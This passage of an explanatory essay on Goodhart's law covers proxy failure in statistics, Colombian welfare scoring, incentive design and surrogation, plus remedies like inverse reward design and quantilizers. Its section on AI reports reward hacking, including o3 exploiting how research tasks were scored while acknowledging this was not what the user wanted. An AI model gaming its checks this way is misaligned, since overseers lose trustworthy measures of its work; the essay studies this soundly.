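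Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments had found that training too hard on a reward model makes a language model worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of V, so the answers a reward model overrates tend to be bad in other ways.

One of their examples shows how much independence matters. Suppose trials measure exceptional treatments perfectly but measure ordinary ones, with V between −1 and 1, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and zero on average for every level of V. But a very high score nearly always belongs to an ordinary treatment with a large error, so the average V of the selected treatments cannot rise above 1 in the long run. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, since the best of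 the ordinary treatments need the smallest errors to reach a high score.)

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Many of these failures are instances of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

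| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing a high P also means choosing a lucky error | The winning exercise programme is worse than its score |
| Extremal | P and V no longer go together when P is extreme | The clinic spends nearly everything on mobility |
| Causal | Someone changes P in a way that does not improve V | A drug suppresses extra heartbeats but does not heal the heart |
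| Adversarial | People with other aims react to the use of P | Household E pays off part of its mortgage to qualify for a grant |

Extremal failures can happen because the relation between P and V was always more complicated than it looked, or because it changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the second case with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, lowering a patient's systolic blood pressure from 160 to 130 is usually good for them, but lowering it to 60 causes a medical emergency.

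The variants call for different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls the regressional variant the easiest to handle, since Bayes' rule can correct for it. The extremal variant is harder because the relation between proxy and value can change sharply with little or no warning. If a clinic has never seen what happens when m is above 5, better statistics will not help it.

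The easiest variant to correct can still be severe. The clerical mistakes are regressional because they are random errors, and they removed almost all the benefit of choosing treatments that scored above 4.

### Harmless, useless or harmful

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by their cause. More recent theory is about what happens to V as people select ever higher values of P. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form occurs.

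The tail of the value matters too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which selection remains useful if the value has a heavier tail than the error. This helps when measuring wealth, because the largest fortunes are many thousands of times the average, and a valuation that is off by 30% will not make an ordinary household seem as rich as a billionaire. Fitness is different because nobody can run thousands of times faster than average, so an absurdly fast recorded time is probably a timing error.

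Most of this work assumed that the error was independent of the value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption in two cases. In the first, the value and the error together follow a normal distribution but may be correlated. If a is the variance of the value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance (positive if they tend to rise together), then for a high threshold m,

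E[V | P > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When c is 0, the fraction is the reliability. The fraction is positive whenever a + c, the covariance of V and P, is positive. So if everything is jointly normal, any proxy that correlates positively with the value keeps helping, however strongly people select by it. Selection can do harm only when there is some departure from this pattern, such as when the relation is nonlinear, as in the clinic.

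Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because V keeps rising even though the correlation between P and V among the selected options falls towards zero. The correlation falls because the selected options have similar scores, and the remaining differences between those scores are mostly error. So if a university finds little relation between entrance scores and later performance among the students it admitted, the scores may still have been useful for choosing them.

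In the second case, selection is harmful because the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones tend to go with the lowest values. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected options approaches zero, the lowest possible value. In one version, doubling a high threshold cuts the average to about a quarter. The average falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. The example is constructed, so it doesn't show how common such proxies are, but it does show that how heavy the tail is isn't a reliable measure of danger when errors depend on the value.

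The word "catastrophic" is used for different outcomes. In the title of Kwa and colleagues' paper, it means that selection is no better than chance, while in *Take Goodhart Seriously* it means that the expected value falls without limit.

### When a rough proxy is good enough

The theorems about useless and harmful selection describe what happens as P becomes extreme, but many decisions never involve extreme values of P. If someone chooses among ten treatments, there is a 99% chance that none of the ten results contains one of the clerical mistakes. The 0.95 correlation is then a fair guide to how well the choice will go.

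A rough proxy also works well when the options differ by much more than the typical error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives results for three options with equally spaced true values. The gap between neighbouring options and the disappointment are both in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
| --- | --- | --- |
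| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

People choose the wrong option most often when the options are close in value, so their mistakes do little harm. With a gap of 0.2, they choose wrong more than half the time, but even the worst option is only 0.4 below the best. The disappointment hardly shrinks, however, so they should still distrust the winning score. The original paper understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

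An incomplete proxy can be good enough if the choice doesn't change the parts of the value that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot holds every omitted attribute fixed, a suitable proxy for the rest matches V exactly. If the clinic protected its hearing budget and spent only the remainder, more mobility care would always improve its patients' health. But someone has to know which omitted parts need protecting.

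They also prove that small steps can be safe even when the parts compete, if the proxy counts the parts where an extra unit of resources currently does the most good. This assumes that the robot reduces the omitted parts only when doing so increases the counted ones. At m = 1 and h = 9, a little more mobility care adds about nine times as much health as the lost hearing care takes away. The clinic can therefore safely use m as its measure for a while, if it checks patients' hearing and stops in time.

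Finally, a proxy that cannot identify the best option may still identify good ones. In the example with clerical mistakes, treatments that score above 2 have an average V of 2.27, far above the average for all treatments. A health service that shortlisted all of them would do well, but one that shortlisted only those scoring above 4 would end up with treatments barely better than average.

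## What happens when people or machines are rewarded by the proxy?

Households, doctors and contractors can learn how they are scored and change what they do to score higher, and developers can train an AI system until it does something similar. Once a reward depends on a proxy, the error P − V may therefore grow, even if it was small when people chose the proxy. The people who use a proxy can also come to treat it as the thing they wanted, even when every reading is accurate.

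### Goodhart and Campbell

In the 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy, because it had tended to rise and fall with spending and prices. Several such relationships then broke down. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets, according to his account reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's Law* (2018). He recalls that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the property crash of 1973 and 1974.

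At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked in passing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* credits the popular version, a later rewording about measures that become targets, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's statement is about a relationship between two quantities, and nobody has to cheat for it to be true. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, customers may move their money into another kind, and the first kind will no longer be a good guide to spending.

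Campbell (1976) argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the process it was meant to monitor. Corrupting the number and distorting the process are different kinds of damage. When Household E pays off part of its mortgage to qualify for a grant, it corrupts the indicator, but its wealth stays the same. When a clinic neglects hearing care because its funders look only at mobility, the process gets worse, even though the mobility figures may be accurate.

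### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the early 1990s, Colombia introduced a proxy means test called the Census of the Poor. It gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its home, utilities, education, income and members. Urban families that scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipalities interviewed families and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the scores of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003.

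At first, many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula for the score. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found that most matched the scores on record. So whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers from which the program calculated them. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same recorded answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers to others in the same municipality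 and month. Of these, 97% were below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

The recession of 1999 probably made more people poor, but it would not explain why scores piled up just below 47, because a recession would lower scores generally. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which were not used to decide who got benefits, and found no cliff in any of them. They then worked out how many combinations of answers led to each score, and found that the formula itself did not produce a cliff either.

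The manipulation also followed political incentives. The cliff was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election. The effect was modest, with a one standard deviation increase in political competition going with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the size of the cliff. Cliffs were slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, which might make cheating riskier. This evidence is weaker, because such places differ in other ways that the researchers could only partly adjust for. Camacho and Conover (2011) conclude that information and incentives, as well as culture, matter for corruption.

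An estimated three million people had their scores changed, roughly a third of the number who should have qualified. If everyone who should have qualified also did, about one in four people below the cut-off did not belong there. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

Some of the changes may have done good. The Indonesian proxy means test missed about half of poor households, and an official who lowers the score of a poor family that a formula has missed is correcting a mistake. But an official who trades scores for votes has little reason to favour those families over others. The changes also made the scores less reliable for research. Researchers often estimate a programme's effects by comparing families just above and just below a cut-off, assuming that the two groups are nearly alike. That assumption became weaker after 1998, because some of the families just below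 47 were there because somebody had changed their scores.

When the Colombian government started a second census in 2003, it changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. This made it harder for officials to work out which answers would produce a score below the cut-off, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating the second census too. People who don't know the formula can still guess that hiding a possession such as a motorcycle will lower their score.

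### A bonus for half the job

A reward can go wrong even when nobody in a workplace falsifies anything. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main result follows from the fact that an employee will spend no time on a task if another task pays more per hour and is equally tiring.

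Suppose a doctor spends *a* hours a week on mobility care and *b* hours on hearing care. The doctor likes working up to a point and, on a fixed salary, would choose to work 10 hours in total. Working more or less than this makes the doctor worse off by (a + b − 10)²/2. Patients need both kinds of care, so the benefit to them is V = a × b. The clinic can measure *a* but not *b*.

With a fixed salary, the doctor has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the hours equally, as the clinic asks. Now suppose the clinic adds a bonus of 2 for each hour of mobility care. The doctor wants to maximise

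2a − (a + b − 10)²/2.

The doctor now gains 2 and loses nothing by moving an hour from hearing to mobility, so *b* falls to zero. The doctor then adds hours of mobility care until the personal burden of another hour, *a* − 10, equals the bonus of 2.

| Pay | Mobility care (a) | Hearing care (b) | Benefit to patients (a × b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Salary and a bonus for mobility care | 12 | 0 | 0 |
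| Salary and an equal bonus for both | 6 | 6 | 36 |

With the bonus for mobility care, the doctor works 20% more and the measured output more than doubles, but patients are much worse off because they no longer get any hearing care. The clinic would do best to reward both tasks equally, but if it can't measure hearing care, it should pay a fixed salary. Even a tiny bonus would be harmful in this example, since any difference in pay is enough to move all the doctor's hours to mobility care.

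Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model can explain fixed wages even where employers have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives, conditions that seem to favor a bonus. In the example, the mobility measure has no error, and the problem is the doctor's strong response to the bonus, since a doctor who ignored money would have kept treating both groups of patients.

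Real doctors would probably shift less than this, because many would hate to neglect deaf patients whatever it paid. The harm also depends on both tasks being necessary. If an hour of either kind of care were equally useful to every patient, the benefit would be a + b, and the bonus would raise it from 10 to 12. If the clinic can measure hearing care only roughly, equal bonuses for both tasks would make the doctor's pay depend partly on luck. If the doctor dislikes this risk, the clinic has to pay more to make up for it, so it may be better off with weak bonuses for both tasks than strong ones.

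Some evidence supports the general pattern. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) describes a study in which Australian workers, mostly in manufacturing, made less effort to help each other when promotion decisions emphasised individual performance.

### Giving the proxy too much weight

People can also make mistakes with a proxy when their pay doesn't depend on it. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* tested the argument that weighing proxies is too complex for people to do consistently. Participants judged policies for controlling pollution. In one set of judgements, they weighed a policy's cost against the illness that pollution would cause, and in the other, against the level of emissions, a proxy for illness.

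The value someone places on a proxy should be consistent with the value they place on the outcome it stands for. Suppose someone thinks preventing ten cases of illness is worth $1 million, and cutting emissions by 100 tonnes would prevent five cases on average. Under the simplest assumptions, the cut should be worth $500,000 to them. If they would spend $900,000 on it, they are giving emissions too much weight.

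Nearly all the participants made this kind of mistake, and the bias was large enough to lead to substantially worse choices in a simulated policy decision. The researchers tested whether people relied on their best guess about how much illness the emissions would cause, on an imagined worst case, or on a general attitude about which goals matter more. The third explanation fitted much better. Someone who thinks health is more important than money may give emissions a high weight for that reason, without working out how many illnesses a given reduction would prevent.

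### Do managers forget what a measure is for?

Accounting researchers study surrogation in companies. If a company uses a survey to measure customer satisfaction, a manager who surrogates acts as if the aim were high survey scores.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the aim itself. People surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several measures of the same aim, perhaps because having more than one measure makes it easier to remember that none of them is the aim. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) reports a later experiment in which people surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing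 it made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers.

When an experiment pays people according to a measure, it can be hard to tell whether they lost sight of the goal behind the measure or just wanted the money. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), 80 online participants played the manager of a water treatment plant and chose among nine ways to cut costs, all of which kept the water within the acceptable range but could make it less safe. Half received a fixed payment, and the other half received 20% of the savings. Higher-numbered choices counted as more surrogation, and the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation. But a participant who remembered that the plant existed to provide safe water could still have picked a cheaper treatment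 for the money, so the result fits the multitask model at least as well as it fits surrogation.

Better evidence that people forget the real aim comes from situations without a bonus. The abstract of a research seminar, *Surrogation*, reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or treat the measure as if it were the aim, even when it did not affect their pay. It also reports support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the real aim in mind. Consistent with this, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that greater brain activity and longer response times went with less surrogation. This association does not show that telling managers to think for longer would help.

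The working environment also seems to matter. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that a more flexible system of performance measures reduced surrogation in decisions about new products. The effect appeared when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. Akinyele found no significant difference between a controlling organisational culture and a flexible one, but with 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

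The best-known business example is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, whose article the NZ Herald reprinted, argue that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers. The bank tracked this by counting how many products it sold to each customer, and raising that count replaced building relationships as the goal. Tayler also worked on the 2012 and 2013 experiments.

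I would be surprised if this explained what most of the employees did.

Someone who opens an account in a customer's name without asking presumably knows that this does not build a relationship. Harris and Tayler themselves mention sales quotas, relentless pressure and financial incentives, which are enough to explain the fraud. Surrogation is a more plausible explanation for the behavior of the managers, who accepted ten poor accounts to get one good one and may have believed that more accounts meant a better bank.

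### When the measure becomes a person's own value

A manager who surrogates is mistaken about the company's aim. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a more personal change, in which a measure replaces what someone cares about in their own life. This happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. Someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps, or a student arrives at university out of curiosity and leaves caring about grades.

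Nguyen's objection applies even when nobody cheats and the measure is accurate. People's values need to fit their particular lives, and they find out what fits by trying things and adjusting. An institution's measures have to mean the same thing to thousands of people who have never met, so their designers remove the details that vary from one life to another. A person who adopts such a measure as a value is therefore living by something that suits the institution, and has stopped adjusting it to fit their own life. For example, someone with a bad knee might do better to swim, but swimming doesn't add to a step count.

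Value capture goes further than the earlier case of a means becoming an end. People who come to want money for its own sake may have done so by themselves, but in value capture someone else has chosen the form that the value takes.

Defenders of metrics usually reply that simple measures let people work together and hold each other to account. Harris and Tayler warn about metrics but still call them crucial, because a strategy may be too vague to guide anyone without numbers. MIT Sloan Management Review is more combative, and compares blaming metrics for bad management to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The comparison isn't quite fair, because managers can be paid according to metrics, while drivers aren't paid according to their speedometers.

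Still, the reply is a good one for institutions. Colombia's scores even helped researchers detect that the scores were being manipulated. If mayors had handed out health insurance at their discretion, there would have been no formula to recalculate and no sharp drop at 47 to find. But a government can use a poverty score without anyone adopting it as a personal value, so the benefits of coordination do not answer Nguyen's worry about the person with the step counter. They show only that abolishing the numbers would be the wrong response to that worry.

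### AI systems that learn to raise the score

*Reward hacking* is when an AI system scores well on the measure used to reward it without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Developers train many systems by repeatedly adjusting them towards whatever behaviour scored higher. This can strengthen behaviour that exploits a flaw in the measure, even if the system doesn't want the reward or understand the measure.

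In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made an early measurement of what happens to a value as a language model gets better at raising its proxy. This is difficult to measure when the value is the opinion of human judges, so they used a large reward model in place of the judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. At first both scores rose, but later the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

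For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the improvement in V roughly followed

d × (α − βd),

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and has disappeared at twice that distance. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. The large model was itself only a stand-in for people, so the experiment shows how one proxy comes apart from a better one.

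More recent systems exploit their tests in ways that people would recognise as cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see how the research tasks would be scored, much as Colombian officials cheated more precisely once they had the formula. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

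METR asked o3 ten times whether its approach to one such task matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Its answers were therefore accurate about the user's aim, even though it did not pursue that aim. This looks more like the behaviour of the Wells Fargo employees than like surrogation, although a model's account of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

### Is there one theory of proxy failure?

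John, Caldwell and colleagues argue that many of these cases have the same cause. Their 2023 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails*, describes systems in which a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. They claim that whenever the proxy is imperfect, this practice creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They call the result *proxy failure* and say that it is often only partial.

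The French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails as a proxy for dead rats. Some people cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they could breed. Dopamine helps animals learn which actions are worth repeating, but an addictive drug can raise dopamine without providing anything the animal needs. Peahens may choose mates with impressive tails because healthy males can grow them, which favours males that put more resources into their tails.

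The theory explains why fixing a proxy may help only temporarily. If the regulator changes the measure, the agents adapt, and the regulator has to change it again. John and colleagues call this a proxy treadmill, and Colombia's second census could be seen as one round of it. The theory also explains why proxies often remain useful. Cheating has drawbacks, and a company that rewards its staff for something worthless may go bankrupt before the measure becomes completely meaningless.

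The journal published the article with comments from other researchers. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argued that a varied and changing pool of agents limits proxy failure, so pressure on any one proxy need not make it fail. Higgins and colleagues applied the idea to psychology, where they see a trade-off between how easy a measure is to read and how faithfully it represents its target.

Peacocks are the hardest case to fit into the theory. When a government pays for rats' tails, its goal is fewer rats, and anyone can check whether the number has fallen. But a peahen does not choose a mate in order to have healthy chicks, and evolution has no aims, so whether the tail has failed as a proxy depends on which goal a biologist attributes to the system. Brains raise the same problem, because someone has to decide whether the goal is survival, reproduction or what the person would want on reflection.

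A proxy can also become less accurate without anyone being worse off. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a benign case in which the correlation between proxy and value falls among the selected options while the value keeps rising. Evidence that a proxy has become less accurate is therefore not enough reason to stop rewarding it.

The theory does not explain some of the mistakes in this area. The participants who gave too much weight to emissions were doing nothing that could weaken the link between emissions and illness. They would have made the same mistake if that link had been stable and everyone had known exactly how strong it was, because they never used it to work out what a cut in emissions was worth.

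## How should one decide when the measure is known to be a proxy?

People often have to keep using a measure after they learn that it is a proxy. A health service, for example, has to choose an exercise programme without a perfect measure of health. It can shrink noisy scores towards the average and avoid attaching large bonuses to them. It can also look for signs that a proxy doesn't reflect health, and limit the damage in case it misses them.

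### Using measures that fail in different ways

Suppose a health service compares three exercise programmes by the step counts from patients' wristbands. A nurse also measures how far each patient walks in six minutes, and the service converts both results to points on one scale of health benefit.

| Programme | Step count | Walking test | Average | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
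| A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 6.5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

The two measures differ by 1 point for A and C but by 11 for B, so one of them probably no longer tracks health in programme B. Perhaps B's patients get a discount for reaching a step target, and some of them shake the wristband to reach it. The disagreement does not show which measure is wrong, since the nurse may have made a mistake instead. But with step counts alone, the health service would have had no reason to investigate.

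If it has to choose before it can investigate, it would still select B if it averaged the two scores. It would select A if it ranked the programmes by their lower score, because a programme then has to do well on both measures. But when the errors are just noise, the lower score is less accurate than the average. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, the average has a typical error of 1.41. The lower score is about 1.1 points too low on average, and even after correcting for that, its typical error is 1.65.

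A second measure is useful only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. If a patient shakes two brands of step-counting wristband, both would record steps that the patient never took. Neither step counts nor walking tests measure hearing, so a clinic could score well on both while neglecting its deaf patients.

Developers of language models face the same problem when they combine several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for combining them. However, in an experiment in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), combining reward models improved the true reward only slightly. Reward models may share many of their mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes giving less weight to a reward where the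 models and the human judges are uncertain, but this would not catch an error that they all make confidently.

### Checking a sample against a better measure

Sometimes a better measure exists but costs too much to use on everyone. It is worth using on a sample only if the result could change the decision.

Suppose a health service can fund one of two programmes. It knows that the established one produces 50 QALYs. The new one has excellent step counts. There is a 70% chance that the counts reflect real exercise, in which case the programme would produce 80 QALYs, and a 30% chance that they don't, in which case it would produce none. The expected benefit of the new programme is 0.7 × 80 = 56 QALYs, so the health service would choose the new programme if it had to decide now.

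A perfect check would let the health service choose the new programme when it works and the established one when it doesn't. The expected benefit would rise from 56 QALYs to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 QALYs, so the check is worth 15 QALYs. If the health service pays up to £20,000 for a QALY, it should pay up to £300,000 for the check.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose that walking tests on a sample of patients would flag 80% of worthless programmes and 10% of good ones.

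| Result of the check | Probability | Expected QALYs from the new programme | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 31% | 18 | Established programme (50) |
| No alarm | 69% | 73 | New programme (73) |

The expected benefit is now 0.31 × 50 + 0.69 × 73, or about 65.9 QALYs. The check is therefore worth 9.9 QALYs, or £198,000. In general:

value of a check = expected V of the best choice after seeing the result − expected V of the best choice now.

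If the established programme produced only 10 QALYs, the new one would be the better choice even after an alarm. However much we learned from them about step counts, the same walking tests would then have no value for this decision, because their results would not change it.

Which cases people check also matters. In the earlier example of trials with clerical mistakes, one result in 1,000 was wrong, but about 97% of the results above 4 were. A random sample of 100 trials would have a 90% chance of containing no mistakes, while a recheck of ten results above 4 would find nine or ten mistakes. Someone about to pick a high-scoring option should therefore check the high scores, although a random sample is the right way to estimate the average error.

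Checks can also discourage cheating. Suppose a family can get an extra $100 in aid by hiding its motorcycle, and inspectors visit one family in 20. The government would have to fine each family it caught about $2,000 to cancel the expected gain from cheating. Few poor families could pay that, so the government would probably have to pay for more visits instead.

A better measure of wealth is usually a proxy as well. A careful survey of consumption could expose an error in a wealth estimate based on a list of possessions, but consumption also leaves out part of wealth.

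### Treating the stated objective as evidence

People who write a score for an agent to maximise usually have certain situations in mind, and the score may be badly wrong in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her score does not penalise lava. A robot that maximises this score will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

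*Inverse reward design* treats the score as evidence about what the designer wants. It has four steps:

1. Start with a set of objectives that Alice might have, and a probability for each.
2. For each objective, work out how likely she would be to write this score. The assumption is that designers tend to write scores that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind.
3. Update the probabilities using Bayes' rule.
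4. Choose a plan that does well even under the worst of the plausible objectives.

The second step uses the formula

P(score | objective) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how good the robot's behaviour would be, according to that objective, in the situations Alice had in mind. A larger β means a more reliable designer.

For example, suppose that going around the grass loses 2 points because it takes longer. Crossing it loses 5 points if grass matters to Alice and none if it doesn't. She can write a score that penalises grass or one that ignores it, and β is 1. She would then include the penalty 95% of the time if grass mattered and 12% of the time if it didn't. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass matters, seeing the penalty raises that probability to 89%.

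Lava is different because there was none in the situations Alice considered. A penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour in those situations, so she was equally likely to leave it out whether lava was harmless or disastrous. The probability that lava is dangerous stays at 50%, and a cautious robot goes around it. The caution has to come from the fourth step, because a robot that maximised its average score across the possible objectives would act exactly as if it were certain of the average objective.

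In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests on simulated maps, robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the score literally, even when their sensors had no category for lava. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of ground Alice had considered, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot could go to the lava, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors read as a target. All the robots did worse when a program first sorted the ground into dirt, grass and target, the literal ones because the program sometimes classified lava as the target, and the cautious ones because they had to infer Alice's objective from the program's classifications.

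This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. A cautious dinner robot might refuse to serve any healthy dish that its designer had not considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

A more serious objection is that the robot's model of the designer may be wrong. Suppose the costs are the same as for grass, but the robot mistakenly believes that Alice considered maps with lava. It would then treat the missing penalty as deliberate, and seeing her score would make it less cautious, lowering its probability that lava is dangerous from 50% to about 5%.

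*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that a designer write a separate score for each environment, so she doesn't have to find one that works everywhere. The robot then combines the scores, treating each as independent evidence about the true objective. But if the designer forgets the same thing in every environment where it matters, the robot will become more confident that she doesn't care about it.

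The method also needs a true objective to infer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer knows this objective implicitly, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly assumes that people could specify their preferences if they had enough time. This is reasonable for Alice, who would have mentioned lava if she had thought of it, but less so for someone comparing Ann, who walks well, with Bob, who hears well. More time might not reveal how much weight that person gives to each ability.

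### Limiting how hard to push the proxy

An agent can also do less to raise the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
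| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy and the true acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's usual answers. But the third answer has the highest proxy score and is the worst of the three, so a model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would do worse than one that answered as usual.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those that people would ordinarily take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top share, q, in proportion to how common each action is. Applied to the three answers, it gives these results:

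| Top share used (q) | Average acceptability |
| --- | --- |
| 100% (usual behaviour) | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 2% (always the highest score) | 0.40 |

A quantilizer also limits the expected harm from anything the proxy doesn't measure. It never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. Suppose doctors would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 treatment plans, and one of the plans has a side effect that takes away 1,000 days of the patient's health. The proxy doesn't measure the side effect, and the other plans do no harm. A doctor's ordinary choice has an expected harm of one day. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of plans has an expected harm of at most 10 days, and one that chooses from the top 1% has at most 100 days. If the harmful plan has the highest score, an agent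 that maximises the proxy causes 1,000 days of harm.

This bound can fail to protect people when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires two particular choices in a row, and each has a 1% chance under ordinary behaviour, so the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions at each decision could raise the chance of each choice to 10%, and the chance of disaster to 1 in 100. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to series of decisions by having the agent choose a whole policy.

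Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the part of the value missing from the proxy can make an outcome much worse but can improve it only by a limited amount. If the possible loss is limited but the possible gain isn't, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating people. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that an agent that maximises a mixture of the proxy and a bonus for ordinary behaviour can still settle on a single action, which may be harmful.

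Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In one, the true aim was for a one-legged robot to hop forward without falling, but the proxy was how far it leaned. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task but did somewhat worse in the other two. This is good evidence that quantilizers prevent some failures, but weak evidence that they use the proxy well enough to improve on what people already do.

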